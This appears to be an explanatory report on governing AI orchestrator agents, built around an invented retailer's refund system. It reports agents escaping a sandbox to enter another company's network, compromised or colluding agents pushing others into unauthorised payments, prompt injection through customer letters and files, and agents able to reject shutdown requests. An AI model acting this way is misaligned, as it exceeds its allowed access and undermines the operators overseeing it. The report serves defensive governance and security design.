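# AI agents that oversee other AI agents: how to govern, baseline and independently judge them

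## What an overseeing agent is and what powers it holds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out through other software and uses the result to choose the next. Engineers call each connection to other software, such as a search engine, payment system or email account, a tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, lists the parts of such a system as the model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. According to the guidance, some systems can also create further agents to handle parts of a job.

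An overseeing agent is an AI agent with authority to direct, check, restrict or stop other AI agents. An organisation that runs many agents must assign their work and catch their mistakes, and it may give that job to an overseeing agent. A single error by the overseeing agent can affect every agent beneath it, which is the first reason for special controls.

An orchestrator is an overseeing agent that divides a goal into tasks and assigns them to other agents, called worker agents. A judge is a separate model that assesses the orchestrator's decisions against written criteria. An enforcement point is ordinary software that allows or blocks an action and that the agents cannot alter.

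The judge and the enforcement point are easy to confuse. A judge can assess a case that nobody foresaw, but like any language model it can make mistakes. An enforcement point applies a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, the same way every time, so it cannot determine whether a customer deserved the money. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend something similar to each. They suggest a secondary agent that validates new tasks against policy before execution, and a central software check on identity and authorisation at every request. Sources use different names for the agents' roles. Anthropic writes of a "lead agent" with "subagents" or "teammates", while the six agencies suggest the roles of Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, where the Actuator is the agent that makes changes.

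### One refund at an invented retailer

The example from here on is an invented online retailer with 40 worker agents, which answer customers, issue refunds, reorder stock and adjust prices. Together they take 10,000 consequential actions a day (ones that move money, change a record or commit the company to something). That is about seven a minute around the clock, and an average of 250 a day per worker. At one minute each, checking them all would take 21 people working an eight-hour shift every day. One orchestrator assigns the workers' tasks, issues their temporary credentials (the digital keys that other systems accept as proof of permission) and can pause any worker.

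A customer writes that a £180 coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The retailer's managers have already set the goal of settling refund requests under the published returns policy. The orchestrator divides the work into four tasks: find the order, compare the claim with the policy, pay the refund, and write to the customer. It gives the first two to a worker that can only read records. When that worker reports that the claim qualifies, the orchestrator assigns the payment to another worker and issues a credential that lasts ten minutes and covers only this order, up to £180.

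The judge receives a copy of that decision, including the task, the chosen worker and the credential, and checks it against the retailer's criteria. One criterion might be that a credential grants no more access than the task requires, so a credential that works for every order in the system would fail.

The payment worker then makes its tool call, a structured request to the payment system to return £180 against the order number. The enforcement point, which sits between the worker and the payment system, confirms that the credential is still valid, that the customer paid at least £180 and that nobody has refunded the order before. The retailer also requires a person to approve refunds above £100, so the enforcement point holds the request until a member of the finance team has looked at the order and the photograph and approved the refund. The payment then goes through, and the orchestrator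 assigns the last task, the message to the customer.

The surrounding software writes the log throughout. The entry for this refund records the assignment, the credential, the judge's verdict, the exact tool call, the rule that held the call, the approver's name and the result. No agent should be able to edit that entry, so the six agencies advise operators to isolate agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a commercial system that already keeps such records. The company's hosted agent service has an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an operator can reconstruct a whole run.

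The check at the moment of payment matters because earlier permission decisions can be out of date. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation lets a customer-support agent rely on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses those old decisions to reach account functions, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If each request had been checked afresh, the attacker could have done much less.

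### Four powers

Settling the refund used three powers over worker agents: assigning work, granting permissions and approving actions. The retailer also had a fourth power, stopping an agent, which it did not use. A company can give each power to a different holder.

Assigning work means choosing which agent does what, and on what instructions. Granting permissions means deciding what an agent is able to do, including things nobody has asked it to do. The six agencies illustrate the difference with a software-update agent that has write access across a company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In a press release, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) similarly says that failures are most likely where organisations do not distinguish an agent's ability to act from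 the scope of its access.

An approval is narrower than a permission. The payment worker's credential would let it send any refund on that order up to the limit, whereas the finance team's approval covers one payment and is given just before the payment is sent. Under the agencies' guidance, only the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval.

Stopping an agent can mean pausing it, withdrawing its credentials or ending its session. This limits further damage but doesn't recover anything the agent has already sent. It can also cause harm. For example, an orchestrator that wrongly paused every refund agent in the week after Christmas would leave thousands of customers waiting.

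An orchestrator built only to coordinate holds only the first power. It can waste effort and send workers after the wrong thing, but it doesn't decide what they may do or whether a given action goes ahead. It becomes an overseer in the full sense when someone gives it the other three powers, which can happen without anyone planning to build an overseer. Suppose the retailer's engineers wrote their orchestrator to route customer messages. They later had it issue credentials, because permanent keys were a security risk, and added the pause function after a worker spent a night repeating the same stock order. Each change was sensible, but the orchestrator now holds three of the four powers. It would hold all four if the finance team, behind on its queue, let it approve larger refunds. How to divide these powers is a separate design question.

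### Orchestrators from one laboratory

The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 is a well-documented example of a coordinating orchestrator. A user's question goes to a lead agent, which plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory, because the system truncates the agent's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The lead agent then creates subagents that search in parallel and report back. It decides whether to create more subagents or finish, and a separate agent adds the citations.

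Delegation caused most of the difficulty. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. Given only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. They also found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

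On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Much of the gain probably came from doing more searching, so the result is not a measure of good supervision. The system did best on questions that split into independent searches. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

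As Anthropic describes it, the lead agent had little authority over its subagents beyond assigning them work. It waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. During evaluation, Anthropic used a model as a judge to score the system's finished output from 0 to 1 on criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness and source quality. This is different from assessing an orchestrator's decisions to delegate and to grant access.

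All four powers appear in a later product, an experimental feature of Anthropic's coding tool that is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead session that creates teammates and assigns them tasks, though teammates can also pick up unclaimed ones. With one exception, teammates start in the lead's permission mode, so a user who turns off permission checks for the lead also turns them off for the whole team. Requests for permission to act go to the user, and no teammate can answer them. When a teammate submits a plan, however, the software immediately approves it in the lead's session without the lead reviewing it. The lead can stop a teammate only by sending a shutdown request, which the teammate may reject with an explanation, but the user can stop a teammate directly. Users can also attach small scripts that block tasks from being created or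 completed according to set rules. Such a script works as an enforcement point if the agents cannot edit it.

Anthropic's hosted service gives the lead agent somewhat more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a lead agent can delegate one level down and have up to 25 subagent threads open at a time. A developer can list the permitted workers and limit each one's tools. By default, though, the lead agent can also define new workers while working, which receive its own tools, and all the agents share one set of files and stored credentials. A lead agent that creates such a worker is in practice granting permissions as well as assigning work. It can also write a program that runs many agents in the background without prior approval, although permission rules still apply to the individual tool calls.

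### Guardian agents

Companies shopping for this kind of oversight will mostly find it under the name "guardian agents", a term coined by Gartner. Gartner's June 2025 press release defined them as "AI-based technologies designed to support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI" (Gartner, 2025). The definition covers both assistants that help users review content and partly or fully autonomous agents that redirect or block other agents' actions. Gartner sorted the uses into reviewers, which check AI output; monitors, which track actions for later follow-up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions and permissions during operation. Only protectors have anything like the powers to grant, approve or stop.

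Gartner used plainer wording in its February 2026 market guide, quoted in an article in The Hacker News: "Guardian agents supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries." The term "guardian agent" only partly overlaps with "overseeing agent". A tool that reviews text for a human user can be a guardian agent without overseeing any other agent. The retailer's orchestrator has a protector's powers, although nobody sold it as one. Some products remove the distinction between guardian and orchestrator by adding oversight functions to the orchestration software, which is one of six delivery models in Gartner's guide.

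Gartner's adoption figures for 2025 cover AI agents in general. In a May webinar poll of 147 chief information officers and IT leaders, 24% had deployed a few agents and another 4% had deployed more than a dozen, while half were still researching and experimenting. A separate survey of 360 IT application leaders, reported in Gartner (2025), found that 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent. This figure is higher at least partly because it includes pilots. Gartner's figure for guardian agents is a forecast that they will make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030.

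The 2026 market guide describes guardian agent deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots". IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports Gartner's estimate that businesses spent less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents, and its forecast that this share will reach 5 to 7% by 2028. Gartner expects the number of agents to grow far faster. Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026) reports its projection that an average Fortune 500 company will go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028, far more than the retailer's 40.

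These polls and forecasts come from Gartner, which sells advice on the market it named. People who attend a webinar on AI agents are unlikely to represent companies at large. The Hacker News article came from Orchid Security, a vendor in the field, and a press release from another vendor, Wayfound (2026), includes Gartner's notice that its research consists of opinions and should not be read as statements of fact. The polls are still a rough guide to what companies have in place. IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026) reports one poll of 298 British and American infrastructure leaders, taken in June and July 2026. In that poll, 95% said their organisations had suffered at least one agent-related incident in the past year, and 15% had automatic circuit breakers to stop a runaway agent.

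## Deciding whether an agent needs governance of its own

Controls cost money and slow work down, so the retailer has good reason not to apply its strictest ones to every agent. The argument for treating the orchestrator differently rests on four claims: an overseeing agent can use other agents' permissions, those agents act on its messages without checking them, its actions look authorised in the logs, and its errors spread to the agents it directs. Each claim is true of only some overseeing agents, so a company has to test them against the agent it runs.

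### Using other agents' permissions

The retailer's orchestrator can't send money itself, but it can issue a credential to a payment worker and tell that worker to pay, which has the same effect on the bank balance. An agent's reach is all the permissions it can use directly or by directing and empowering other agents, and nearly all of this orchestrator's reach is indirect. Removing its power to issue credentials would reduce that reach but not eliminate it, because the orchestrator could still use the standing permissions of any worker that follows its every instruction.

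This step fails for an agent that can only read and report. Suppose the retailer added a monitor that read the log each night and emailed the finance team a list of odd refunds. The monitor couldn't pay anyone or grant anything, but it would still carry some risk. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) sorts agents into four autonomy levels: observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. It notes that agents that only observe can still expose data or produce inaccurate output, and that agents that advise can also anchor the judgement of people who trust machines too readily. If the finance team stopped checking refunds that weren't on the monitor's list, the monitor would in practice be approving those refunds.

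The step is also weaker where an enforcement point limits what the orchestrator can cause. A person must approve refunds above £100, so the orchestrator can cause only smaller refunds by itself.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse an agent's permissions without taking the agent over. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler collected usage statistics, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,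 and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The user had no right to touch that file. According to Hardy, the fundamental fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and could not keep them apart. The engineers first added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for one file, and the compiler could write the output only there. The retailer's ten-minute credential for a single order uses much the same idea.

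The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the term to AI agents in a hypothetical procurement scenario. An organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and deal with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not, and no alert goes off.

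Like the compiler, the procurement agent has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none. This can happen to any agent with broad permissions, whether or not it directs others. An orchestrator is more exposed because it also acts on reports from its workers, any of which may contain a request that came from someone else. If a customer's letter persuaded the retailer's read-only worker to report a false claim as genuine, the orchestrator could issue a credential to pay it.

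*Trust the Brand, Lose Control (2026)* tests this version of the problem with a benchmark of 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator works with four subagents, one of which has a harmful private goal. Every action in the shared workspace needs the orchestrator's authority, so that subagent can do damage only by getting the orchestrator to act on its advice.

### Trusted messages

Workers have to follow most of the orchestrator's instructions to get anything done, but they may also follow instructions they should question. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness (2026)* reports a scheduling experiment in which agents representing university staff and students treated unverified claims that something had been cancelled as sufficient authority to change earlier commitments. Some did so even though they recognised that nobody had verified the claim.

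A message from the agent in charge may carry more weight than one from a peer. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested this in simulated workplaces. They corrupted one agent at a time and had it try to get another agent to take a harmful action while keeping up its normal role. In a software company, a corrupted lead agent succeeded against the programming agent 83% of the time, compared with 6 to 28% for agents in other roles. At a financial newspaper, a corrupted chief editor succeeded against the writer 68% of the time, compared with 18 to 41% for the other roles.

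The pattern was not uniform. The software company's lead agent never succeeded against the agent that ran the code, whereas the designer succeeded half the time. Some of these rates probably rest on only a few cases. Position mattered as well as rank, since agents in the software company could directly message only the lead, which could message everyone. Lower-ranking agents could also influence those above them. When the newspaper's writer was corrupted, it got the editors to take the harmful action in 94% of cases. An overseeing agent can therefore wrongly trust the agents it oversees, as well as be wrongly trusted by them.

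This step fails if workers, or software acting on their behalf, check the content of an instruction against something the orchestrator doesn't control. Checking only the sender is not enough, because a digital signature proves that an instruction came from the orchestrator, and a compromised orchestrator can still sign bad instructions.

### Logs that look normal

In the procurement scenario, the attacker's payments go through under a trusted agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to detect the fraud. The security vendor Wing Security claims more broadly, in an article in The Hacker News, that logs hide who made a request because they attribute the activity to a shared agent. In its example, a new employee without access to detailed customer records gets those details by asking the marketing team's agent about lost customers. Wing sells a product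 meant to find such gaps, so the article is weak evidence of how common they are, but the mechanism is plausible.

Better records can solve part of this problem. The retailer's log already links each refund to its assignment, credential and approver. If it also recorded the customer's original message, an auditor could find refunds that nobody had asked for. A mistake is harder to find when the customer did request the refund and the credential was valid, but the orchestrator should have refused it. The log entry would look normal, so an auditor would have to reconsider the decision itself.

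A single log entry may also look harmless when the sequence is not. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a software installation, a credential lookup and an outgoing request, each ordinary in isolation. It recommends monitoring the whole chain of an agent's tool calls. This would help with any agent, so it is a stronger reason to improve logging for all agents than to treat overseers differently.

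### Errors that spread

An orchestrator that misreads the returns policy can pass the mistake to every refund worker at once, whereas an error by one worker affects only the refunds that worker handles. The benchmark *PEAR (2025)* tested systems in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan, and found that attacks on the planning stage were especially harmful because they influenced every later step.

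*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a compromised orchestrator with compromised workers in a debate system. The orchestrator sent the same question to five worker agents, which proposed answers, read one another's and revised their own. It then combined the results into a final answer. All six agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers asked the system 100 questions without interference, then compromised one or more agents and counted how many of the correct answers became wrong. The percentages below suggest that the system had originally answered a little over 50 questions correctly.

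| Subverted agents | Correct answers turned wrong | Tasks with an unauthorised read or write |
|---|---|---|
| One worker of five | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two workers, colluding | 17.0% | 60% |
| Three workers, colluding | 28.3% | 49% |
| The orchestrator | 100% | 100% |

The orchestrator's 100% result was close to inevitable because the orchestrator wrote the final answer and controlled the tools for changing files. Once subverted, it could ignore the workers. Liu and colleagues call the result unsurprising and use it partly as a yardstick for their other attacks. The result shows how much damage an orchestrator in that position can do, but not how likely anyone is to compromise one.

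The workers' figures are more informative. Even a colluding majority usually failed, and at most 3.3% of the honest agents that began with the right answer abandoned it. These agents had been told to criticise one another, so workers that receive orders may not resist as well. With newer models, three colluding workers turned fewer correct answers wrong, 6.9% when every agent ran on GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. As workers become harder to exploit, more of the remaining danger comes from the orchestrator, unless better models also make the orchestrator harder to subvert.

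An honest orchestrator can stop errors as well as spread them. In one case, three of the five workers drew on fabricated documents and proposed the same wrong answer, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and answered correctly. In another case, a user asked only for an address update, but a file contained an instruction to make a payment. Two workers favoured paying before the debate and all five did after it, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent given the same task read the file and changed only the address.

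The claim that errors spread fails where an overseeing agent reviews independent work and cannot act on a bad consensus. It is strongest where the overseer sends one instruction to many workers and the instruction takes effect before anyone looks at the results.

### Counting reach

The power to grant permissions can greatly extend an agent's reach. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the retailer's 40 workers has five permissions and no two workers share any. Each worker then has a reach of 5, while an orchestrator that can grant all of these permissions has a reach of 40 × 5 = 200.

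Let *p* be the probability that an attacker compromises a given agent within a year, and assume it is the same for every agent. An agent's expected exposure is its reach multiplied by *p*, which is 5*p* for one worker and 200*p*, or 40 times as much, for the orchestrator. If *p* is 1%, that is 0.05 permissions for one worker and 2 for the orchestrator. The 40 workers together also have an expected exposure of 200*p*, so a retailer that secured every worker but neglected the orchestrator would have addressed only half of the total expected exposure.

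The two halves differ in how likely a compromise is and how many permissions it exposes. If workers are compromised independently, the chance that at least one of the 40 is compromised in a year is about 33%, but each compromise exposes only five permissions. The orchestrator has a 1% yearly chance of exposing all 200 at once. To bring the orchestrator's expected exposure down to that of a single worker, the retailer would have to cut that chance by a factor of 40, to 0.025%.

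Equal odds are a simplifying assumption, and the true odds could be higher for either the workers or the orchestrator. Refund workers read messages from strangers all day, while the orchestrator mostly reads the workers' reports. But it receives reports from all 40 workers, and a hostile message could reach it through any of them.

The assumption that no permissions overlap also matters. If all the workers shared four of their five permissions, there would be only 4 + 40 = 44 distinct permissions, and the orchestrator's reach would be about nine times a worker's. Independent limits reduce that reach further, so a permission the orchestrator can't use without a person's approval shouldn't count in full.

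The count's largest omission is severity, because it gives looking up a delivery date the same weight as changing a price. A single worker that can set every price in the shop to a penny may be more dangerous than an orchestrator whose 200 permissions only allow reading. The count also ignores reversibility. The retailer can correct a price or perhaps cancel a stock order, but it can't unsend an email containing a customer's address. Counting permissions separately misses the danger of combining them. Permission to change a customer's bank details and permission to pay refunds are each fairly ordinary, but an agent with both could send money to a stranger. The total of 200 also excludes the harm from pausing every worker, which requires none of the workers' own permissions.

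The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Working out an agent's reach is a useful first step, because it identifies which actions to classify, including those it can take only through other agents.

### Special governance or the ordinary kind

Gartner objects to applying the same governance to every agent. It says companies either lock agents down or trust them fully. According to Gartner, tight rules on simple agents slow delivery and drive staff to build their own agents in secret, while loose rules on autonomous agents raise operational, security and compliance risks. It recommends light controls for agents that only observe, and continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback and automatic circuit breakers for agents that act alone. It forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises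 will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after something went wrong. Gartner's press release gives no basis for that figure.

The objection is sound and supports stricter rules for some orchestrators. But Gartner's levels describe what an agent does itself. Read literally, they could rate the retailer's orchestrator too low, because it never writes to a customer's account or sends a payment itself. A company that uses the levels should rate an overseeing agent by the most consequential action that it or its workers can take.

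In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, and so face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Established principles such as least privilege (giving each user or program only the access its task requires) apply to both. The agencies also acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always translate well to autonomous agents. The two positions are compatible because ordinary security practice already gives administrators' accounts more scrutiny than other accounts, and a company can put an orchestrator in that stricter class.

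The journalist Timothy B. Lee goes further in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, August 2025). He argues that people have long delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and that many of the methods they use to supervise them will also work for AI agents. He accepts that some organisations will supervise their agents badly and that some agents will cause harm. He appears not to have revised the argument since.

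His experience with a coding agent taught him that approving each step works poorly. He often didn't understand what the agent was asking to do, grew tired of the requests and began giving blanket permission for common commands. He has more faith in limiting what the agent can access. He thinks least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to employees, because a company can create a fresh copy of the agent for each task and put it in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the files and tools it needs. People can then review the result before using it, as software companies already do with tests, experienced reviewers, gradual releases and the ability to undo changes.

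This is a good description of how to supervise a worker that writes code, but it fits an orchestrator less well, because coordinating many tasks requires more access than doing any one of them, and because an orchestrator's instructions can take effect immediately. The retailer can't stop a refund after the money has gone, as a programmer can reject bad code before release. The retailer could follow Lee's advice more closely by starting a separate orchestrator for each order, with no authority over any other order. Something would still have to create those orchestrators and set their permissions, though ordinary software might do it.

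A commenter on Understanding AI objected that sandboxing works only until an agent is capable enough to break out. Events in July 2026 gave that objection some support. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), agents in an internal OpenAI test exploited weaknesses in their environment, reached the internet and entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any person's knowledge or approval. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted several days and included data theft.

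This seems to greatly weaken Lee's claim that nobody need closely monitor an agent once it is in a sandbox, at least for the most capable models. His case for least privilege holds up better, because the Cloud Security Alliance says the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure that had broader access than it needed. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says OpenAI relied on a single assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test and should have made another each time the agents acquired a new capability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). The organisation in the procurement scenario makes a similar mistake by reviewing permissions only at deployment.

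Ordinary methods therefore seem the right starting point. They work well for limiting what an overseeing agent can access, but are much worse at determining whether it used its authority sensibly within those limits. A manager can judge an employee's decisions from a modest number of cases, but the retailer's agents take 10,000 consequential actions a day. The case for additional governance is strongest when an agent has wide authority, has discretion in using it, and makes more decisions than people can review.

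### Which agents need extra controls

Deciding whether an agent needs governance of its own starts with whether it has power over other agents. An agent that can grant permissions, approve actions or stop other agents is a candidate for extra controls. So is an agent that only assigns work, if its workers carry out whatever it asks. Job titles are a poor guide because they can overstate or understate an agent's power. An agent called an "assistant", for example, may issue credentials.

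Next, the company should list the actions within the agent's reach, cross off any that an independent limit would block, and assess the rest by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An orchestrator that can use 200 read-only permissions for public product pages needs little more than normal security. One that can move money or disclose customers' addresses needs more, even if it can use only a few permissions.

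An agent can also warrant higher priority if other agents or people act on its output without checking it, as the finance team might with the nightly monitor. The same applies if outsiders can easily influence what it reads, either directly or through its workers.

An agent warrants extra controls when it has power over other agents and could use that power to cause serious or irreversible harm before a person or an independent check could intervene. The retailer's orchestrator meets that test. The pricing worker oversees no other agents, so it doesn't meet the test, but it still needs a firm limit on how far it can move a price. The nightly monitor needs only basic controls as long as the finance team keeps checking refunds that the monitor hasn't listed.

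The company should repeat the assessment whenever an agent gains a tool, a permission or another agent to direct. If the retailer had assessed its orchestrator only when it was routing customer messages, the assessment would have missed the orchestrator's later power to issue credentials.

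## Dividing authority between the orchestrator, its judge and people

A company can bring an overseeing agent under control in six steps. It lists the agent's powers, removes those the agent doesn't need, assigns the rest to separate roles, sets an expiry time on each power it grants, names a person who is accountable for the agent, and keeps the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's control. It removes unneeded powers early because this usually takes less work than building checks around them.

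### Listing powers and removing some

The main ideas for dividing authority date from the era of shared mainframes. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for computers with many users. Saltzer and Schroeder valued one of these, least privilege, because it limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Another, separation of privilege, requires two keys for an action, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause harm. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command.

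Separation of duties applies the same idea to a whole process, dividing it so that no party can complete it alone. At the retailer, one party decides that a customer is owed a refund and another releases the money.

The list of powers has to include indirect ones. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Checking O'Hara's own access is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to change who has access, or change who may make that change, and so on. The same applies to the retailer's £100 limit on refunds without human approval. The orchestrator can't edit the limit itself, but if one of the stock workers can edit the settings file that contains it, the orchestrator could tell that worker to raise the limit.

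Suppose the retailer's list has four entries: assigning tasks, issuing credentials for any order and amount, pausing any number of workers, and write access to the log, which an engineer granted during testing and forgot. The retailer can remove the log access at once. The orchestrator needs credentials for only one order at a time, so the retailer stops it from issuing wider ones. The orchestrator was given the pause function to deal with a single runaway worker, so a limit of three paused workers would cover that need and prevent it from halting all refunds. The retailer also rejects the finance team's idea of letting the orchestrator approve larger refunds, because it would then be approving payments it had initiated.

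Removing a power means someone else must handle any case that needs it. If four workers malfunction at once, a person has to pause the fourth. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a company can reasonably leave a power in place if removing it would create a long queue for a harmless action.

### Assigning the rest to separate roles

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend basing the separation on defined roles, such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries, a mechanism for reaching agreement and expiry dates on delegated authority. They leave the details to each organisation. At the retailer, the worker that looks up orders is a Reader and the payment worker is an Actuator. The orchestrator directs both but doesn't have either worker's access. If a customer's letter fools the Reader, money can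 move only if the orchestrator acts on the Reader's report and the Actuator's request passes the enforcement point.

The agencies also say that no agent should modify its own privileges or start an unapproved delegation without an expiry timer and a recorded grant chain (who gave which permission to whom). The ban on self-modification is too narrow if read literally, because an orchestrator could still extend its reach by widening a worker's access. The retailer therefore caps each worker's permissions, and no agent can raise the cap. The agencies' wording also leaves it unclear whether a delegation with a timer and a record still needs approval. People could not approve thousands of credentials a day, so the retailer lets the orchestrator issue narrow ones without approval and requires a person to approve anything wider.

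The agencies suggest that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve one with high stakes. They don't say where moderate ends and high begins. The retailer might require the judge and a second stock worker to approve a £2,000 stock order, and a person to approve a £20,000 order as well.

Agreement among agents is weak protection on its own. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. In the address-update case described earlier, all five workers favoured an unauthorised payment after discussing it. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake. Multi-agent approval is therefore most suitable for actions the company can reverse.

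More fundamentally, the agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Human approval for high-stakes actions is then presumably meant to keep a low-risk system from doing riskier work. By that standard, the retailer's orchestrator may already have too much authority, because it can cause payments to be made and customers' addresses to be disclosed. All of this is expert advice, and the agencies report no measurements of how well it works.

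Roles also need rules, and some rules suit software better than others. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a test with four questions:

- Can a system observe the event before or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough to automate?
- Can the system intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

If the first three answers are yes, the company can enforce the rule while the agents run. If any of them is no but the evidence survives, the company should rely on a later audit. People should handle rules that depend on contested values. In their example of a procurement agent, software can enforce a list of approved vendors, but ranking suppliers fairly requires human judgement and periodic audits.

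A rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price passes the first three questions, so the retailer gives it to the enforcement point. A rule that a credential must grant no more access than the task requires takes some interpretation and comes up too often for people to apply, so the retailer gives it to the judge. Koch and Wellbrock derived their test from 24 existing sources and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that assigning rules this way involves judgement and suggest that future work measure how often different people would agree on the assignments.

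### Authorising an action where it executes

Even with clear roles, a company must decide which component finally authorises an action. Fatmi (2026), of Faramesh Labs in New York, argues in *Faramesh* that it can't be the orchestration software. This software turns a model's reasoning into a proposed action and passes it to a tool on the assumption that the action may go ahead, after which it can't refuse the action. Fatmi concludes that authorisation has to happen at the point of execution, in a check that every action with outside effects must pass. The January 2026 paper describes a design for such a check, which would handle the coffee-machine refund as follows.

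1. The payment worker proposes an action, *I*, which is to return £180 against a certain order.
2. Software converts the proposal to a standard form, *A* = Canon(*I*), with fields such as the actor, operation, resource and amount. Requests that differ only in wording or field order should produce the same *A*. The software then computes a hash, *h* = H(*A*), which is a short fingerprint of the standard form.
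3. A decision function, *d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*), compares the action with the policies *P* and the current state *S*, which might include how much the retailer has refunded that day. The result is permit, defer or deny, and identical inputs always give the same result.
4. The software adds the decision to a log, along with the policy version and a fingerprint of the state. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so later tampering is detectable.
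5. If the decision is permit, the software signs a permit tied to *h*. The payment system rejects any request that arrives without a matching, unexpired permit.

The software would defer a refund above £100. When the finance team approves it, the approval becomes part of *S*, and the software evaluates the action again. If another worker has refunded the order in the meantime, or the managers have tightened the policy, the payment fails despite the approval. It also fails if the software can't reach a decision.

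Fatmi tested a prototype with synthetic requests on one Apple M1 workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. A single process handled 7,800 actions a minute, over a thousand times the retailer's average rate. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a million duplicate requests caused no action to run twice. In 200 trials where the check timed out or an operator had switched it off, the system always denied or deferred the action.

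One result is hard to reconcile with these findings. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, that means seven in every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit, which would be about seven a day at the retailer. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test. The measure may therefore have counted attempts that the system had blocked.

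The prototype shows that such a check can be fast and consistent under controlled conditions. The tests did not cover whether the policies were good, or whether the conversion to standard form would withstand an attacker who tries wordings the designer hadn't anticipated. The paper's refund case contains no experiment. It is an argument that a log of payments can show that a refund happened but not why the system allowed it.

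The claim that orchestration can't authorise actions is also partly a matter of definition, because Fatmi counts any mandatory check as a separate boundary, wherever an engineer puts it. Koch and Wellbrock's orchestration layer includes policy engines and approval gates, which are ordinary software, so their advice to enforce policy in the orchestrator conflicts less with Fatmi's view than it appears to. The retailer's orchestrator is a language model whose decisions a well-written message might change, so on either account it should not have final authority over actions.

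The check covers only requests that pass through it. If the payment worker still had an old key that the payment system accepted directly, the orchestrator could have the worker pay without any check. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

### Combining three authorities

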